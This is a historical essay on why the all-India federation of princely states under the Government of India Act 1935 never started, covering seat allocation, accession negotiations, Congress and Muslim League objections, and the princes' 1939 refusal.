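Parliament divided the Viceroy's work between two offices. The Governor-General would run the federation, and a separate representative of the King, usually called the Crown Representative, would conduct the Crown's relations with the princely states. One man could hold both offices, and in practice the Viceroy did. Singh noticed that the word "Viceroy" did not appear in the Act.

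This gave the princes the separation from the government of British India that Alwar had requested in 1921, and federal ministers would have no authority over paramountcy. The separation was less complete in practice, because a Viceroy who wanted to defend a state against his federal ministers would still need their co-operation in his role as Governor-General.

The Act neither defined nor limited paramountcy. It preserved the Crown's existing rights and obligations towards the states, and provided for the use of the King's forces in carrying out the Crown's functions there. A ruler who joined would therefore be subject both to the federation, which would make laws on the subjects he had accepted, and to the Political Department, which would keep its undefined right to intervene in everything else.

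Haksar and Panikkar had hoped in 1930 that a supreme court would protect the states' autonomy. The Act's Federal Court could settle disputes over how much power a ruler had given the federation. It could also hear appeals from the high courts of federated states, and litigants could take some cases on to the Privy Council in London. But it could not decide whether the Political Department had exceeded its authority, so the Act gave the Standing Committee very little of the relief it had wanted.

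The states that paid tribute had more to gain, because the Act provided for its remission. Tribute came to 74 lakhs of rupees in 1932, and Mysore paid a third of the total. But the Act also provided for the federation to deduct the value of a state's immunities, such as the right to keep customs duty, from that state's share of federal taxes.

### Seats and members

The federal legislature would have an upper house, the Council of State, and a lower house, the Federal Assembly. The states had about two-ninths of India's population but received a much larger share of the seats.

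| House | Total seats | Seats for the states | States' share | States' seats in proportion to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of State | 260 | 104 | 40% | 58 |
| Federal Assembly | 375 | 125 | 33% | 83 |

If the two houses sat together, as the Act allowed in some cases, the states would have 229 of the 635 votes.

The part of the Act's First Schedule headed *Representatives of Indian States* divided these seats among the states. In the upper house, allocation followed rank more than population. Hyderabad received five seats and the other four 21-gun states three each. The six 19-gun states received two each, although Travancore had over five million people and Kalat had 342,101. Bikaner had one seat for every 468,000 people, and Hyderabad one for every 2.9 million. Allocation in the lower house was closer to population, with 16 seats for Hyderabad, seven for Mysore and one for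 Bikaner.

In 1932 the medium-sized states had wanted an upper-house seat for each of the 108 Chamber princes, but the Act gave only 44 states upper-house seats of their own. More than a hundred others shared seats in groups of two to five. The smallest states, which the First Schedule did not name, shared two upper-house seats and five lower-house seats.

Rulers would appoint the states' members of the legislature without having to hold elections, and could sit in it themselves. If a ruler had his own upper-house seat, his member would normally serve for nine years. Rulers who shared an upper-house seat would usually take turns filling it for a year at a time, and those who shared a lower-house seat would choose a member together.

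Each ruler in a group normally had one vote when the group made a joint choice. But the ruler of Pudukkottai, in the south, had three votes, enough to outvote his two partners. If the rulers tied, they could draw lots.

### Two tests for starting the federation

Under section 5, the King could proclaim the federation only after both Houses of Parliament had asked him to and enough states had joined. Together, those states had to be entitled to choose at least 52 members of the upper house, half of the states' seats, and had to contain at least half of the states' total population, which the First Schedule lists as 78,981,912.

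Ashton argues that the federation could have started without Hyderabad if the other twenty-three states with salutes of 17, 19 or 21 guns had all joined.

| States | Number | Upper-house seats | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 guns, without Hyderabad | 4 | 12 | 16,169,622 |
| 19 guns | 6 | 12 | 10,017,165 |
| 17 guns | 13 | 20 | 13,458,240 |
| Total | 23 | 44 | 39,645,027 |
| Required by section 5 | | 52 | 39,490,956 |

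The twenty-three states exceed the population requirement by only 154,071 people and fall eight seats short of the seat requirement. Even with Hyderabad, they would have had only 49 seats, which is still too few. Ashton's claim is therefore wrong under the Act as Parliament passed it.

The mistake comes from using an earlier rule. In November 1932 the states' ministers had agreed that the federation would need half of the states with their own seats in the upper house, and more than half of the states' population. Ashton's 23 states would have passed, since they were more than half of the 44 states with their own seats. But Parliament counted seats instead of states, and the small states' shared seats made up a third of the total.

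Ashton was still right that the federation did not need Hyderabad. The twenty-three states could have made up the missing eight seats with, for example, Alwar, Junagadh, Bhavnagar, Nawanagar, Cooch Behar, Rampur, Benares and Jind, which had one each. The federation needed at least thirty-one states to start without Hyderabad, or twenty-seven with it. In either case, the great states could not start it without some lesser ones.

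A shared seat counted towards the 52 if at least half of the rulers in the group joined. The King could move a state to a different group to leave fewer seats empty, provided this did not harm any state's interests.

### Who could block it

It would have taken at least eight rulers to stop the federation on the population test. The eight most populous states (Hyderabad, Mysore, Travancore, Kashmir, Gwalior, Jaipur, Baroda and Jodhpur) together had 40,459,500 people, just over half of the states' total population.

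If the Nizam of Hyderabad stayed out, refusals by seven other states could be enough to fail the population test and block the federation, whereas at least twenty would have to refuse if he joined. The federation could still go ahead without Hyderabad, but every other large state's decision would then matter much more.

The lesser states could block the federation in a different way, through the seats test. States below 17 guns had less than a third of the states' total population but 55 upper-house seats, two more than they needed to keep the others below the required 52. Their veto would have been much harder to organise, however, because only twenty of these seats belonged to individual states. The rest belonged to groups, and a group's seat would still count unless more than half of its rulers refused.

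Regional blocs could also have used the seats test to block the federation. The states of Rajputana, western India and the Punjab, whose rulers had largely run the Chamber, had 44 seats in the Act's regional divisions, too few to block it by themselves. With the Central India division they would have had 61, which was more than enough.

Under the rules, a ruler had reasons both to join early and to wait. If many seats were empty because states had not joined, the members from states that had joined could appoint extra members to up to half of those seats for a year at a time. For instance, if the states had only just reached 52 upper-house seats, their members could appoint another 26. The states would then have 78 of the 234 members, or a third instead of a quarter.

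A ruler could still apply to join after the federation began. For the first twenty years, he needed only the King's acceptance. After that, both houses of the federal legislature would have to ask the King to admit him. A cautious prince could therefore let others test the federation first, but if too many princes waited, it would never start.

### What Congress and the Muslim League objected to

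Congress objected mainly to the Governor-General's reserved powers, according to Ashton. Indian ministers would take office at the centre, but the Governor-General, a British official, would control the army and foreign policy and could overrule them on much else. These safeguards reassured Conservatives in Britain but made the offer of self-government look hollow to Congress.

Congress's other main objection was that the princes would appoint the states' members of the federal legislature, who would also vote on laws for British India. The Act met neither of the demands Gandhi had made in London in 1931, that the states' members be elected and that their subjects' rights be guaranteed.

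The distribution of seats gave Congress a practical reason to object as well. A majority in the lower house required 188 votes. Of British India's 250 seats, Muslims had 82, according to the *Comparative Statement of Minority Representation under the Government of India Act, 1935*. Even if Congress had won the other 168, it would have been 20 short and would have needed the support of Muslim members or some of the princes' appointees to govern. This suited Hoare's aim of keeping real control in British hands.

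The Muslim League feared that Hindus would dominate the centre and that Muslims would have too little protection there. Muslims had been given 82 of British India's seats in the lower house, about a third, although their share of the population would have earned them only 67. Once the states' 125 members took their seats, those 82 would be only 22 per cent of the house.

Some of the states' members would probably have sided with the Muslim League, since the Nizam of Hyderabad, a Muslim, would alone have appointed sixteen. But the Hindu rulers of Mysore, Travancore, Kashmir and Gwalior would together have appointed twenty, and the League could not be sure that any prince's appointee would put Muslim interests ahead of his ruler's.

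These objections concerned the terms of the federation and did not yet amount to a demand for a separate Muslim country. Ashton quotes the historian Peter Hardy, who found that Muslim politicians fought the 1937 provincial elections assuming that India would stay united under some kind of federation.

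## Why did the accession talks of 1935 to 1939 end in refusal?

Officials in Delhi and London disagreed from the start about how to ask the princes to join the federation. In September 1935 Arthur Lothian, an additional secretary in the Political Department (not the Lord Lothian who had studied the franchise), wanted to ask them immediately. Under his plan, political officers would give every ruler the same draft Instrument of Accession, tell him the minimum list of subjects he had to accept, and invite him to name the limitations he wanted. Each ruler would commit himself before the government settled the details with him.

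Sir Richard Carter at the India Office thought this "a trifle crude", and his colleagues proposed a much longer procedure. The Secretary of State and the Viceroy would first agree on which limitations they could accept, then discuss the draft in London with the princes' lawyers. The princes would comment on it, officials would work out standard limitations for different classes of state, and the princes would comment again. No one would ask a ruler whether he meant to join until these steps were complete.

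Lothian objected that fixing standard limitations before hearing what the princes wanted was a waste of time. He believed that even those who disliked federation thought it inevitable, and that the government should "strike while the iron is hot". He won only small changes. In February 1936, after five months of letters, he accepted a procedure that gave rulers six months to list their limitations, on the understanding that this would not commit them to joining. Lothian had probably been too hopeful about quick commitments, since Willingdon had found in 1933 that no prince would give an assurance before he could see exactly where he stood.

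Ministers in London waited because they were afraid that Churchill and the diehards would accuse them of bullying the princes. They also expected the princes to realise for themselves that they would be worse off outside the federation. An India Office official named Patrick told Lothian that, with a little patience, the princes might "swim into the net of their own accord".

When Linlithgow became Viceroy in April 1936, he wanted to move faster. In June the Political Department gave him a timetable with six months between each stage of the talks. He cut the intervals to three months, except for the time the princes would have to consider the final offer. But the draft Instrument, which London had meant to send in the spring, did not reach India until August. The India Office depended on the government's legal draftsmen and on the princes' own barristers, who were "up to their eyes in court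 work".

Hoare blamed Delhi for the delay in his 1954 memoirs, and Irwin at first blamed Delhi too, but the letters of 1935 and 1936 suggest that London was mainly responsible. Irwin changed his mind in 1957 after Lothian presented the evidence to him. Lothian also came to believe that Hoare, as Foreign Secretary, had personally vetoed Delhi's quicker plan. He based this on a passage that Lord Zetland, Hoare's successor at the India Office, had cut from a draft of his own memoirs.

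### The three emissaries

Linlithgow first planned to explain the federation to as many princes as possible at a conference. He gave up the idea because he thought "one or two voluble individuals" might alarm the rest, and decided to approach the rulers separately. He did not want to leave this to the regular political officers, most of whom seemed to know very little about federation, so he chose three emissaries from the Political Service. He also sent the senior political officers a copy of the Act and a guide to it as "a little reading for the monsoon".

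Courtenay Latimer went to Baroda and the states of Gujarat and the Deccan, and Francis Wylie to Kashmir, Rajputana and the Punjab. Lothian took Hyderabad, Mysore, Travancore, Cochin and Central India. *The Story of the Integration of the Indian States* (Menon, 2024) is a reprint of a 1956 account by the official who later helped bring the states into independent India. According to this account, the three envoys were instructed to present the draft Instrument as a balanced whole and quickly clear up the rulers' difficulties with it.

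Linlithgow had wanted the emissaries to tell rulers the most the government would concede on some financial points. Zetland objected that the princes were "shy birds" who might take fright, and insisted that the first visits be exploratory. The emissaries therefore set out in October 1936 with authority to explain the Act and record demands but not to settle them, so a ruler had nothing to lose by asking for a great deal. Linlithgow told the emissaries he hoped the federation would be working by 1 April 1938.

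Wylie reported that none of the princes he had met showed any practical grasp of the Act, and that all feared an influx of federal officials they could not control. Bikaner, who had made the princes' offer in London six years earlier, proposed some 116 limitations and met Wylie's remarks with "scorn and derision". Patiala wanted 40 limitations and walked out of the talks more than once, leaving Wylie with Patiala's legal adviser. When Patiala did take part, he was so bitter that he convinced Wylie he hated the whole scheme.

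Wylie did not take Bikaner very seriously, and thought most of the other Rajputana princes considered him "an out-of-date windbag". Wylie was optimistic on the whole and called the limitations he had collected a fairly reasonable basis for negotiation, but he wrote that in November 1936, several weeks before he reported on Patiala and Bikaner.

According to Menon, the rulers had imagined a much looser union than the one in the Act. They were less interested in whether federation would be good for India than in whether they would be safer inside it or outside. They could not leave once they had joined, and nobody could predict how the Federal Court would interpret the constitution. They therefore felt they owed it to their successors to limit their accession as tightly as they could. This was reasonable, but if every ruler had got all the limitations he wanted, the states would have given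 the federation little power.

In January 1937 Linlithgow asked Zetland to let him "take a few risks" and push the princes hard, without threatening them. Zetland advised caution. Churchill was watching for signs of pressure, and Lancashire cotton merchants and British shipowners were turning against federation because they feared for their trade with India. Zetland met a number of rulers in London that May and concluded that most did not want to join. He compared the Viceroy to a buyer who is tempted to keep raising his offer because the sellers are unwilling. He also warned that a concession that was minor in one state might become serious once every other state had obtained it.

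### Hyderabad's terms

The Nizam of Hyderabad's demands were the hardest to meet. He wanted to keep his own currency and postal system and much of his control over Hyderabad's railways. He asked Britain to guarantee that it would protect his dynasty, and to use only troops from races not politically hostile to his government. He also wanted to keep employing Arabs and Africans in his own army and police, and he kept pressing his claims over Berar.

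The demands about posts and currency had different motives. In 1932 the Indian States Enquiry Committee found that states with their own post offices valued them as emblems of sovereignty. The states also believed the post offices made money, but the committee had heard that ordinary accounting might turn the profits into losses. Fewer than twenty states still issued coins, and one of them, Pudukkottai, minted only a copper piece worth 1/320 of a rupee. Hyderabad was the only state with paper money, and only its currency was large enough to bring in substantial profits, so the Nizam had a financial reason to keep it.

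His advisers admitted that the princes were torn between unity and autonomy, and that "with the Indian States the urge to unity is not dominant". They therefore did not think Hyderabad could readily accept ideas taken from other federations.

The Mulkis, as native-born Hyderabadis called themselves, also opposed federation. They campaigned under the slogan "Hyderabad for the Hyderabadis". They already resented paramountcy and regarded any form of federation as a further loss of independence. Sir Akbar Hydari, the Nizam's chief negotiator, was an easy target for them because he came from outside the state and had supported federation in London. Lothian found him unsure of his own position and doubted that he could "deliver the goods".

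### Tribute, customs and the tax on matches

Federation would save money for the states that paid tribute but cost others a good deal, so no single financial offer could please them all. Mysore alone paid about 24.5 of the 74 lakhs of rupees due in tribute each year. The Indian States Enquiry Committee recommended immediately cancelling any tribute above five per cent of a state's revenue, which would cost about 12 lakhs. It proposed cancelling at least half of the rest within ten years of a state's joining, and all of it within twenty.

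This would have left Mysore paying more than 17 lakhs at first. Sir Mirza Ismail had already told Willingdon that Mysore would stay out unless it was freed from the entire tribute. Willingdon complained that Ismail had "put a pistol at our heads". When Lothian visited Mysore in 1936, Ismail repeated that remission would remove his difficulty. Lothian's financial assistant, J. Raisman, suggested a trade in which Mysore would give up its separate postal privileges and its revenue from taxes on matches and sugar. Zetland worried that other states would expect to bargain in the same way, but by September 1938 he and Linlithgow had accepted a version of the trade in which Mysore would surrender its postal and salt immunities and the government would remit its tribute.

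Some states also paid tribute to one another. The committee found that the receiving states did not want to give up these payments. Some feared that losing them would weaken their claims to superiority over the states that paid. The committee suggested that a formal token might replace the cash, and called the receiving states' attitude "wholly alien to the Federal idea".

The states with customs immunities had the most to lose. In 1932 the states together kept just over 182 lakhs of customs revenue, about two and a half times the total tribute. Nawanagar kept 44 lakhs of this, and Travancore and Cochin about 12 lakhs each. Kashmir and Bhavnagar also benefited heavily. The British cabinet's India committee had wondered whether leaving such states out would be better than admitting them on these terms.

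In 1936 the Government of India made new agreements with the coastal states. Each could keep the duty on goods that passed through its ports into British India, up to five lakhs a year for Nawanagar and two for the others. In return, the states promised not to lure ships away from British Indian ports by improper means, and accepted inspection. These terms were more generous than those recommended by Linlithgow's own parliamentary committee, which would have let a state keep the duty only on goods consumed within its borders.

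The longest financial dispute concerned excises, or taxes on goods made within India. In 1934 the Government of India imposed them on matches and sugar. To prevent factories in the states from undercutting those in British India, it persuaded the states concerned to charge the same rates. All the money from matches went into a common pool, which the government divided according to population, so a state that made no matches could still receive a share. A state that taxed sugar kept the proceeds. Most states benefited from these agreements, but under the Act the federal legislature would decide how to distribute the revenue.

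In August 1937 Linlithgow proposed that the states accept federal authority over these taxes but keep the revenue they already received. He wanted to apply the same principle, which officials called the "status quo", to customs, salt duties and corporation tax, a tax on companies. This would mean amending the Act, and he knew it would anger both Parliament and British India. But he did not think any state would join if it meant losing income, and he expected the princes to demand even more if the government postponed federation.

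Zetland replied in October that the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, did not want to reopen the Conservative Party's quarrel over India. He refused any concession on customs, salt or corporation tax. In November he offered a compromise on matches and sugar, under which the states' share would shrink over a fixed period until the federation received everything. Linlithgow was sure the princes would reject this.

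The two men argued until June 1938, when Zetland agreed to let each state keep revenue from the match and sugar excises, up to the amount it had received in 1936–37. Linlithgow had found a way to write this into each Instrument as a limitation, so the Act did not need to be amended. Zetland made no further concession on customs and insisted that the offer as a whole be final. Linlithgow had hoped to start the federation by that April.

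Menon blames the Political Department, which he says dwelt on what the princes would lose instead of what they would gain. He says the states' representatives avoided taking a position in formal meetings, then privately asked the department for one more concession that might win over "the reasonable section of the rulers", a process he calls a "merry-go-round". Menon was not a neutral witness, because he worked in the Reforms Office, a separate branch of the government that had disagreed with the Political Department. Its head, Sir Hawthorne Lewis, wanted to publish the terms so that the princes would see how good they were, and the Political Department had opposed this. Menon's description of the princes' tactics is believable, but the dispute over matches and sugar lasted ten months mainly because Linlithgow and Zetland could not agree on what to offer the princes.

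### The campaigns in the states

By then the princes faced a new threat. Congress had won the provincial elections of 1937, and soon governed eight of the eleven provinces. That October, activists began a civil disobedience campaign in Mysore. Agitation spread to other large states, including Travancore, Kashmir and Hyderabad, but the small states of Orissa and the Deccan were the most vulnerable because British Indian provinces surrounded them. In Dhenkanal, on the Orissa border, troops had to be kept on standby. In January 1939, the violence in nearby Ranpur culminated in the murder of Major Bazalgette, the British political agent.

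Most British observers, and the princes themselves, thought Congress planned to force the states to hold elections, because the states' elected members might then give it a majority in the federal legislature. The Muslim League's leaders drew the same conclusion in December 1938.

The campaigns in the states were loosely organised. In 1935 the Congress leadership declared that the states' people must carry on their own struggle, and that Congress could offer them only moral and friendly support. N. S. Hardiker, a Congress leader from the Karnataka region, recruited members in Mysore largely to give his branch more influence in the national party. Socialists and other dissidents then took up the Mysore campaign against the party's more cautious leaders. Gandhi criticised the All-India Congress Committee's resolution calling for support for Mysore. In February 1938 Congress allowed its existing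 committees in the states to continue but forbade them to campaign in its name. Activists took this to mean that they could found new committees.

The princes still had good reason to be afraid. In April 1938 Gandhi told Linlithgow that the states must accept the principle of electing their federal representatives. By December he was saying that the states' only choices were extinction or full responsible government. He advised rulers to make friends with Congress, which might before long "replace the paramount power".

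The India Office had expected this sort of pressure to drive the princes into the federation. Instead it made them doubt the protection that the Act offered. Provincial governors had special powers to protect the states, much like those the Governor-General would have in the federation. But when agitators crossed from the provinces into the states, the governors were reluctant to use these powers. Five governors, including Wylie, the former emissary who now governed the Central Provinces, believed that their Congress ministries would resign if the governors used them.

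The governors' inaction led the princes to conclude that a Governor-General with Indian ministers would also hesitate to protect treaty rights outside the federation's control, such as the Nizam's military guarantees and the coastal states' customs rights. They therefore renewed their demand that every Instrument of Accession include a list of these rights enforceable by the Federal Court, and they now had a much stronger argument for it.

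Events in Rajkot, a small state in Kathiawar, probably did not reassure the princes. Its ruler had agreed to let Vallabhbhai Patel, a Congress leader, recommend seven members of a committee on reforms, but then appointed only three of Patel's choices. On 3 March 1939 Gandhi began a fast in protest. *Glendevon (2) 1937-1940 Federation, Jinnah, Congress activism in Princely States*, extracts from a 1971 book about Linlithgow by his son, describes the dispute. Linlithgow, the Viceroy, ended the fast by persuading both sides to refer the ruler's promise to the Chief Justice of India, who decided in Gandhi's favour. Gandhi later admitted that the fast had been a mistake and gave up the dispute. But Linlithgow had arranged for a judge to rule on a prince's promise to a politician, whereas in 1932 his predecessor had refused to let a tribunal bind the Crown over its promises to princes.

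A few days after the fast, Linlithgow assured the Chamber of Princes that Britain would stand by its treaties. He urged the princes to reform their states, limit their personal spending and create popular institutions. In private he told sixteen of the leading rulers that "the old order has gone for ever".

### The offer of January 1939

The government had shown its terms informally to ministers from eight states in September and October 1938. Only D. A. Surve, the prime minister of Kolhapur, was fully satisfied. Ismail wanted Mysore's tribute to end before the federation began. Hydari said it would be a "profound shock" to the Nizam to find federal officials rather than his own administering federal subjects in Hyderabad. All the ministers except Surve also complained that the terms did not adequately protect treaty rights outside the federation's control. When the princes and their ministers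 met in Bombay that November, they said they still believed in federation but needed effective safeguards.

Linlithgow did not change the terms. In January 1939 he sent them to the rulers of all the salute states, with a letter telling them not to expect any substantial improvement. The rulers received the offer at the end of the month and had six months to answer (Hansard 1939). Glendevon dates the offer to the end of November 1938 and may have been thinking of the earlier informal talks, but the government's statement to Parliament is better evidence.

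Zetland had wanted to publish a White Paper at the same time, so that the public would blame the princes if they refused. Linlithgow had talked him out of it, arguing that hostile comment would give the princes an excuse to refuse before they had studied the details. He hoped they could consider the offer calmly, but it reached them in the same month as Bazalgette's murder.

Historians have sometimes confused the date of the princes' refusal. Ashton gives June 1939 in one place and April in another. The parliamentary record shows that the princes refused in June, after a committee of the states' ministers under Hydari had met in April. The committee found the standard Instrument unacceptable without better protection for treaty rights, and a conference at Gwalior supported its findings. The princes and ministers then met in Bombay and passed their resolution on 12 June, as Hansard for 26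 June confirms.

The resolution, printed in full in Hansard for 19 June, called the terms "fundamentally unsatisfactory" for the reasons the Hydari Committee had given, and "therefore, unacceptable". But it added that the princes did not believe Britain could intend "to close the door on an All-India Federation". According to the conference's communiqué, quoted in Hansard, over fifty princes attended, along with representatives of about fifty more.

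The Spectator's *A Check to Federation* (1939) reported that the vote was unanimous but the meeting was not fully representative, since some princes had already said they would join. It interpreted the vote as a rejection of this particular Instrument, not of accession itself, and suggested that the princes might well accept a revised one. That is a fair reading of the resolution, which left room for a better offer. But the government's spokesman in the Commons denied that it was reconsidering the scheme and repeated that the princes could not expect substantially different terms.

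The Congress campaign explains why the princes insisted so strongly on enforceable treaty rights in 1939, but not why they were reluctant in the first place. Bikaner had produced his 116 limitations and the Nizam his main demands months before the Mysore campaign began. Glendevon, however, says that "genuine fear" of the Congress campaign was the main cause of the refusal, and that Mysore's representative at Bombay told Zetland so.

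*The All-India Federation, or the first failed accession* (Akins, 2026) argues more broadly that the princes feared a federal government would come between them and the Crown, whose recognition was the source of their sovereignty. This fits Hyderabad well but Mysore less so, since Ismail's main concern was money, and he had largely got what he wanted.

### The promises Britain doubted it could keep

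Some officials still hoped to win over the states one group at a time. According to Menon, the chief minister of a prominent state told the Political Department after the Bombay meeting that Kashmir, Baroda and the coastal states of Kathiawar would probably join if they could keep their customs rights. In July 1939 Linlithgow asked Zetland to let these states protect those rights in their Instruments of Accession. He believed that if they joined, the tide would turn "strongly in favour of federation".

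Zetland asked why only certain states should have this protection, and how anyone could redraft their old treaties so that a court could enforce them. He also doubted that legal guarantees could "withstand the play of political forces" if British India became determined to remove them. Finally, he asked whether the plan would bring in enough states to start the federation. Linlithgow could not promise that it would, and Zetland rejected the plan.

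The government also did not tell the princes that it might be unable to honour its treaties with them. In March 1939 Sir Findlater Stewart, the senior official at the India Office, considered the Nizam's request for a military guarantee. He concluded that Britain could only promise to honour its treaty obligations "if it could". He thought that saying this openly would be a "confession of weakness", and that the Nizam would consider the promise empty. Stewart therefore recommended saying nothing about treaty rights outside the federation. In the same month Linlithgow assured the Chamber that Britain would stand by its treaties.

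On 17 July Zetland admitted to Linlithgow that "we share their doubts, even if we do not say so". The government was telling the princes to rely on the Governor-General's powers and on Britain's ability to keep its promises, but ministers were not sure that either would be enough. The princes' main objection to the offer was therefore better founded than the government acknowledged. The princes' own solution had a similar weakness, since they would have needed the British to enforce the Federal Court's judgments.

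Glendevon says that Linlithgow had asked to put pressure on the princes before they met in Bombay, but the government had already assured Churchill's supporters that it would not. On 21 August Linlithgow tried persuasion again with the Chamber's Standing Committee at Simla. He told its members that the offer was very favourable, and that if the princes held together, their share of the seats would make them too important for any party to ignore. He also reminded them that leading princes had helped create the federal scheme.

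The Bombay resolution did not bind anyone, and each ruler still had to send his own answer. When war broke out in September, states with 20 of the required 52 upper-house seats had said they were ready to join, by Glendevon's count. They had about 11 million of the 39 million people needed. Some had agreed to join only if their treaty rights were protected.

Britain now needed the princes' men and money for the war and had little wish to quarrel with them. On 11 September 1939 Linlithgow told the central legislature that federation remained the government's aim but that it had to "hold in suspense" the preparations. A week later he wrote to Zetland that they must keep control of the process and be ready to resume after the war if that was still practicable. Glendevon says the princes "felt relieved".

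## Could the federation have come into being?

Linlithgow's suspension of the preparations proved permanent. In March 1940 the Muslim League called for independent states in the Muslim-majority north-west and east of India, and after that the federation in the 1935 Act had almost no chance of revival. Participants and historians have argued ever since about whether it had much chance before. Some mean whether enough princes could have joined for it to start, and others mean whether Congress and the League would have let it survive. It could have started if several things had gone differently at once, but it looks much less likely that it would have survived in the form Parliament had designed.

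### The quarrel over delay

In his memoirs, Samuel Hoare, by then Lord Templewood, blamed both Delhi and Churchill's diehards. Ashton reports that Hoare was convinced the federation would have begun before the war if the diehards had not held up the Act from 1933 to 1935. Irwin, by then Lord Halifax, claimed in his 1957 memoirs that the India Office had worked "night and day" for federation. In a private letter to Hoare, he blamed the two Viceroys who succeeded him. He wrote that Willingdon had liked the princes but disliked the politicians of British India, and that Linlithgow "did not really get on in human terms with anybody".

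Arthur Lothian produced official letters in Delhi's defence, which persuaded Halifax but apparently not Hoare. In a note of 1962, Lothian called Hoare's book "altogether dishonest". Creagh Coen, in *The Indian Political Service* (1971), describes the passage behind this charge, which comes from Zetland's draft memoirs. According to the passage, Hoare had advised the Cabinet to delay. The Cabinet Secretary objected, and the published version recorded only that Zetland's predecessor had "favoured a cautious approach".

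Creagh Coen had been a political officer and dedicated his book partly to Lothian, but he was kinder to Hoare. He suggested that Hoare had sincerely expected slow progress to get the best results, later saw that it had not, and looked for an excuse when he wrote his memoirs. That seems more likely than deliberate deceit, though the only evidence is Zetland's deleted sentence.

Lothian put delay first among the causes of the federation's failure, followed by the outbreak of war, the princes' loss of faith in the Act's protection, their short-sightedness, the ban on pressing them, and the room the Act gave them to bargain. The ban and the bargaining largely explain the delay. Each ruler could hold out for his own terms, nobody was allowed to hurry him, and London and Delhi then spent ten months disagreeing about what to give him. A faster government would still have had to decide how much revenue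 and power to leave with the princes.

### An Act in 1933, or an offer in 1937

Ashton thinks that Hoare may have been right about 1933. The bill moved slowly. Linlithgow's joint committee held 159 meetings before it reported in November 1934, and Churchill held the government up for two months by unsuccessfully accusing Hoare of a breach of parliamentary privilege. But Hoare could not simply have overridden the diehards, and he might have lost the bill if he had tried to force it through in 1933. Creagh Coen reports that the diehards nearly defeated the reforms at a Conservative conference in late 1934, losing by 543 votes to 520.

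The princes were not ready in 1933 either, when four important rulers were leaving the Chamber and none would promise to join.

An earlier Act might also have brought the Congress campaign forward. The provincial elections of 1937 took place under the Act, and the Congress ministries they produced made governors afraid to protect the states. The Mysore campaign began twenty-six months after the Act became law, while the princes waited about three and a half years for their terms. If the whole sequence had started two years sooner and the talks had gone no faster, the campaign could still have begun before the princes received their terms. This is uncertain, because the campaign also grew out of rivalries inside Congress whose timing did not depend on the Act.

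Ashton makes a better case for 1937. He argues that if the offer had reached the princes before the Mysore campaign, they could not have refused it on the grounds they gave in 1939 and would have been "hard pressed" to find others. He thinks most states would have agreed, including all the major ones except Hyderabad. Wylie's early optimism and Sir Mirza Ismail's willingness to state terms for Mysore's accession give his argument some support.

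But the offer Ashton has in mind did not exist in 1937. Its chief attraction was the revenue from matches and sugar, which Zetland conceded only in June 1938. Linlithgow had told Zetland that without this revenue, only fear of staying out could bring a ruler into the federation, and he saw no sign of that fear. To get an attractive offer to the princes by October 1937, Zetland would have had to give way within months of the emissaries' final reports.

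The timetable was already slipping by then. In March 1937 United Press Association's *India's Future* relayed a *Morning Post* report that the princes' questions had made a start in April 1938 impossible and that April 1939 was certain. The *Morning Post* was a diehard newspaper with reason to play up the difficulties, yet the federation had not started even by the later date.

Ashton's own evidence also shows that the princes were reluctant before the campaign began. Sir Walter Monckton, the Nizam's legal adviser, observed in October 1935 that few princes understood that federation meant giving up any sovereignty. He predicted that they would try to keep as much of it as they could once they had to negotiate. An offer in 1937 would probably have won more acceptances than the one in 1939, because the princes had not yet seen provincial governors fail to protect them. It is much harder to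 say whether it would have won enough for the federation to come into being.

If Akins is right that the princes refused in order to protect their direct tie to the Crown, the date of the offer would have made little difference. But this would not explain why leading princes offered to federate in 1930, or why some states were still willing in 1939, after two years of agitation.

### How close it came in 1939

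Copland complains that historians have paid little attention to the federation because it never took effect. He calls the belief that it was doomed from the start "smug hindsight" and says that it came much closer to taking effect than they allow. In an endnote to his essay in *People, Princes and Paramount Power* (1978), edited by Robin Jeffrey, he had already written that a substantial minority of states had acceded and that "a few more larger states" would have been enough to bring the federation into being.

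By Glendevon's count, the states ready to join when war broke out held only 20 of the 52 upper-house seats required. A few large states could have closed the gap in population but not the gap in seats. The eleven states entitled to salutes of 19 or 21 guns had only 29 seats between them. Even if Glendevon's count included none of the eleven and all of them then joined, the total would have reached only 49. The government therefore needed at least thirteen states beyond those Glendevon counted. It also needed a vote of both Houses of Parliament, which, as Creagh Coen points out, people tend to forget. The Conservative right had never promised its approval.

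Enforceable treaty rights were the concession most likely to bring those states in, since the princes had refused to join without them. But when Linlithgow proposed such rights for the coastal states' customs revenue, he could not promise that enough rulers would then join. Some objections, such as Hydari's to federal officials working in Hyderabad, had nothing to do with treaty rights outside the federation. A court enforcing those rights also could not have supplied the troops that the Nizam wanted to defend his dynasty.

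Ashton regards Hyderabad as "a hopeless case" and would have launched the federation without it. The Nizam believed his state could survive as an independent country if he could obtain the port of Masulipatam. Creagh Coen adds that talks with Muhammad Ali Jinnah, the leader of the Muslim League, made the Nizam more determined to stay out. When Linlithgow visited Hyderabad in the winter of 1937–38, Hydari and his colleagues still officially supported federation, but students at the state's Osmania University demonstrated against it.

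British observers often assumed that the smaller states would follow the Nizam. Ashton doubts this, because the other princes did not much like him, and thinks they might just as easily have followed Mysore or Baroda. The Act allowed the federation to start without Hyderabad, provided that at least thirty-one other states joined. Ashton's argument does not explain why neither Mysore nor Baroda gave a lead when it had the chance. Mysore did not break with the other princes at Bombay, even though remission of its tribute was on offer.

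Some people who knew the states well thought the princes needed only a push. One was Narendra Singh, whose father, the Raja of Sarila, had spoken for the small states in London. In *The maharajas' emasculation* (1998), his review of Copland's book for Times Higher Education, he wrote that most small and middling rulers would have complied under the slightest pressure. The only British initiative he could recall in Bundelkhand, in central India, was a Christmas week of cricket, tennis and squash. The resident hoped that playing together might lead the princes to agree about federation.

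Wylie came to a similar conclusion. In a later comment that Creagh Coen quotes, he called the emissaries' tours "a farce" because the emissaries had no line to advocate, and said that Britain had let the princes down by "not giving them a lead". Creagh Coen also repeats a story that George V was furious when the princes criticised the bill at Bombay in 1935. According to the story, the King had the Viceroy tell them so, and they hastily explained that they had not really repudiated federation. If this is true, the King's anger could change what the princes said, but they still did not have to sign anything.

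Pressure would have worked best on the small states, but they had too few people. Even if every state below 19 guns had joined, their combined population would have fallen about a million short of half the states' total. The government would also have had to press some of the great states, and Churchill was waiting for it to do that.

Narendra Singh's father explained the failure differently. He said the rulers who went to London in the early 1930s came away convinced that Congress could not shake the British, so they saw no need to change anything. Hoare had the opposite impression in the autumn of 1931, when the princes talked as if Britain would be gone in five years. Both men may have been right about different princes or different years, since the government crushed civil disobedience soon afterwards.

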